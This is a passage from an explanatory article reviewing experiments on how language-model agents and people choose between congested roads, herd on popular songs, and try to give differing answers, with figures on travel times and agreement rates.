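The warning raised average travel time by only 3 to 5 minutes in the Claude and Gemini groups, partly because most of their agents avoided the recommended road even without the warning. It strengthened that bias, which added 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 for Gemini, but it also made their responses steadier, which cut 9.8 and 5.4 minutes. Because these effects partly offset each other, average travel time alone would have hidden most of the change.

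Reasoning made GPT-5.4 mini much less prone to the trap but made the newer GPT-6 Luna more prone to it. At Luna's default setting, the tip alone kept nearly everyone on one road. Luna's explanations mentioned other drivers in 88 percent of cases even though the message had not, which suggests that the model supplied the warning itself. More reasoning can apparently move a whole population from one shared mistake to another.

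Ezaki and colleagues call a group "frozen" if it is very uneven, few agents switch, and the same road stays busier for at least ten days in a row. Only GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning and Luna at its default setting froze in every run with the original warning, and no Claude or Gemini group did. But the label exaggerates the differences between the models. Three of the five Claude groups met the other two criteria, and just over 20 percent of their agents switched each day, slightly above the 20 percent limit.

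Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge that every prompt asked agents to consider other drivers' reactions, which may have encouraged second-guessing. They used only two identical roads with immediate feedback and did not test groups that combined different models.

### People in the same game

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people online and divided them into twelve groups of 20. Participants played for 40 days, and those with faster trips earned larger bonuses. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times, and the other six saw the tip with the warning.

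People's trips averaged 62 minutes under both messages, exactly what coin tosses would produce in a group of this size. Trips by GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of 20 averaged 73 minutes with the numbers and 96 with the warning. The comparison is not exact, because the instructions given to people didn't ask them to anticipate others' reactions, and the agents had no bonus to earn.

On average, people took yesterday's emptier road 51 percent of the time under either message, but individuals differed greatly. The standard deviation of their personal rates was about 26 percentage points, compared with the 9 expected if everyone had chosen at random with the same probability. Their habits were also stable, as the correlation between a person's rates in the first and second halves of the game was 0.73 under the numbers message and 0.81 under the warning. Agents, by contrast, differed from one another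 by no more than chance would explain, and 98 of 100 agents given the warning took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time.

Many people reasoned as the agents did. Of 119 people who saw the warning and answered a questionnaire, 47 said they usually took the road that looked slower because they expected others to switch, while 38 said they usually took the road that looked faster. Second-guessing harmed the agents but did little harm among people, because other people did the opposite.

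Differences between players also reduce random variation in the total, as the theory section showed, but with habits this varied, this would save only about half a minute. The larger benefit would come from followers and avoiders cancelling each other out in the average. Ezaki and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the balance, but their experiment did not test it separately.

### People and agents on the same roads

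In a further experiment, 240 other people shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents, and everyone received the tip with the warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many. There were eight groups of each composition. The first and last rows of the table come from the separate all-human and all-agent groups:

| Agents among 20 players | People on yesterday's emptier road | Average trip, people (minutes) | Average trip, agents (minutes) | Average trip, everyone (minutes) |
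|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 65% | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 83% | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 91% | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | – | – | 96 | 96 |

The agents continued to avoid the recommended road, and people increasingly took it. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people on that road rose from 62 percent in the first few days to 95 percent in the last ten. People adapted without knowing how many of the players were automated. Their average estimate afterwards was between 63 and 69 percent, whether the true share was 25, 50 or 75 percent. They responded to their own results, switching roads after 73 percent of slow trips and 22 percent of fast ones.

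If ten agents all take the same road, ten people can balance the traffic by taking the other one, but five people are too few to balance fifteen agents. Even if all five take the other road, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, for an average of 70. The groups with five people averaged 71 minutes, so the people balanced the traffic almost as much as they could.

Adding five people to a group of agents cut the average trip from 96 minutes to 71. The agents' average fell by 16 minutes to 80, but the people averaged 44. Across all the mixed groups, 129 of the 240 people averaged less than 60 minutes, the trip time under an even split, and none of the 240 agents did. Drivers who had let these agents choose their roads would have done much worse than drivers who chose for themselves. Ezaki and colleagues raise this possibility but note that they measured only travel times within a game.

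Every group with 15 agents was more unbalanced than every group with 5 or 10, which is consistent evidence that imbalance grows with the number of agents. One weakness is that the organizers filled the groups that needed the most people first, so a group's composition was related to when its members arrived. The main significance test also assumes that the eight sets of groups were independent, although some shared a recruitment period.

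### When agents try to be different

A commuter in the two-road game benefits from doing something different from most of the others. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested that ability on its own. They asked 16 language models and 301 people open-ended questions, such as to name a city or a color. Some had only to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching another player's answer, and a third set for giving a different one. The models' reward was only a statement in the prompt, while the people could win a dollar. The table gives the chance that two players gave the same answer:

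| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of a model agree with one another more than people do when nothing depends on whether they agree. They adjust in the right direction when the task changes, and their written reasoning often identifies the right strategy, which is to avoid the obvious answer. But the copies tend to choose the same less obvious answer. The warned drivers made a similar mistake, since avoiding the road that others seem likely to choose works only if the others don't avoid it too.

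A player who chose uniformly at random among n answers would match any opponent 1/n of the time. Identical programs that don't randomize would always match if they received the same prompt. When two copies of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, were told to give different answers, they gave the same answer 93 percent of the time. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11 percent of the time, and reasoning models generally matched less often than the others.

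Ballestero and colleagues also asked each model to list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, which reduced agreement between copies from 27 to 12 percent. The models could therefore generate enough different answers to have done better in the original task, although they were still poor at randomizing. Other ways of adding variety were less effective. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced agreement, but not by a statistically significant amount. Assigning each copy the age, occupation and other traits of a real participant made the copies behave more like people, but people remained much better at giving different answers.

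### When agents follow one another

Agents that read the same signal can also follow it together. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents worked independently, while others saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues ran 16 separate populations of 720 agents that saw these counts. In half of these populations, they also sorted the songs by popularity.

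When agents saw the counts, their recommendations moved away from their independent judgments in every model. The average shift was about nine times as large as among people when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when they were sorted. People's choices moved back towards independent judgment over time in 15 of 16 populations, but agents' choices did so far less reliably. Reasoning models herded less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human result with sorted songs.

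Hashemi and colleagues warn that the comparison with humans is imprecise, since Music Lab's participants listened to songs and downloaded them. A popular song doesn't get worse as more agents recommend it, so this experiment has none of the negative feedback of an entry game. It is still relevant because a full bar is a reason to stay away but may also be a sign that the bar is good. The songs experiment indicates that agents may respond strongly to popularity as a sign of quality, and the same response from many copies would work against the correction that entry games rely on.

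The agents in this experiment were prompted with different ages, backgrounds and favorite genres, but they still herded. Together with Ballestero and colleagues' results, this suggests that giving copies different personalities is a weak substitute for differences in how they respond.

### Whether mixing models restores variety

An obvious alternative is to combine different models. The best evidence for this is that pairs of different models gave the same answer in only 9 percent of cases when told to differ, compared with 27 percent for pairs of copies. That closes about three-quarters of the gap between copies and humans. But the task was to name a city, so each model could have its own obscure favorite. That isn't possible when there are only two roads to choose from, and different models may well prefer the same one.

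Results from Ezaki and colleagues suggest that this could be a serious problem. Under the warning, fewer than half of the agents took yesterday's emptier road in every model and setting they tested. Suppose a population contained equal numbers of GPT-5.4 mini agents without reasoning, Claude agents and Gemini agents, and each kind behaved as usual. About 10 percent would take the emptier road, and the average trip would take at least 86 minutes. The three models average 88 minutes when they travel separately, so mixing them would save at most about 2 minutes. People balanced the roads because some of them tended to take yesterday's emptier road, and agents who received numbers instead of the warning did so for the same reason. A mixture of models would likewise need some that favor the emptier road and others that avoid it.

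*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) is the one direct test of mixed models in a capacity game, and it is hard to interpret. Seven agents built on six very small language models competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Johnson reports that diversity and learning together made overload more common when the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, and less common when it could serve more.

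However, Johnson calculated the overload rate for the "identical" agents in his main comparison by assuming that each independently tossed a coin weighted to match capacity, not by having language models make decisions. This assumption removes the correlation that makes identical agents risky. The results favored diversity when he instead calculated them for identical agents that learned from their rewards, which did worse under scarcity than any other group, including the diverse learners.

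In the diverse groups, each model only predicted the next attendance figure, and a separate program turned that prediction into a probability of using the resource. An adjustable setting made some agents act on their model's prediction and others act against it. In a version where agents could form groups, they grouped by this setting rather than by model family. Much of the variety therefore came from the setting, so Johnson's experiment provides little evidence of how much variety different models would contribute by themselves.

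Variety in the agents' choices can also come from outside the model. Mori and Johnson recommend letting a language model do the high-level reasoning while a random device makes the final choice. In the two-road game, if a program tossed a fair coin for each of the 50 commuters, their trips would average 60.8 minutes regardless of the traffic message. This would also be an equilibrium, since no commuter could expect to gain by ignoring the coin. But a fair coin works only because the roads are identical. If one road were wider, someone would have to calculate the right odds, and if every agent made the same error, too many would still choose the same road.
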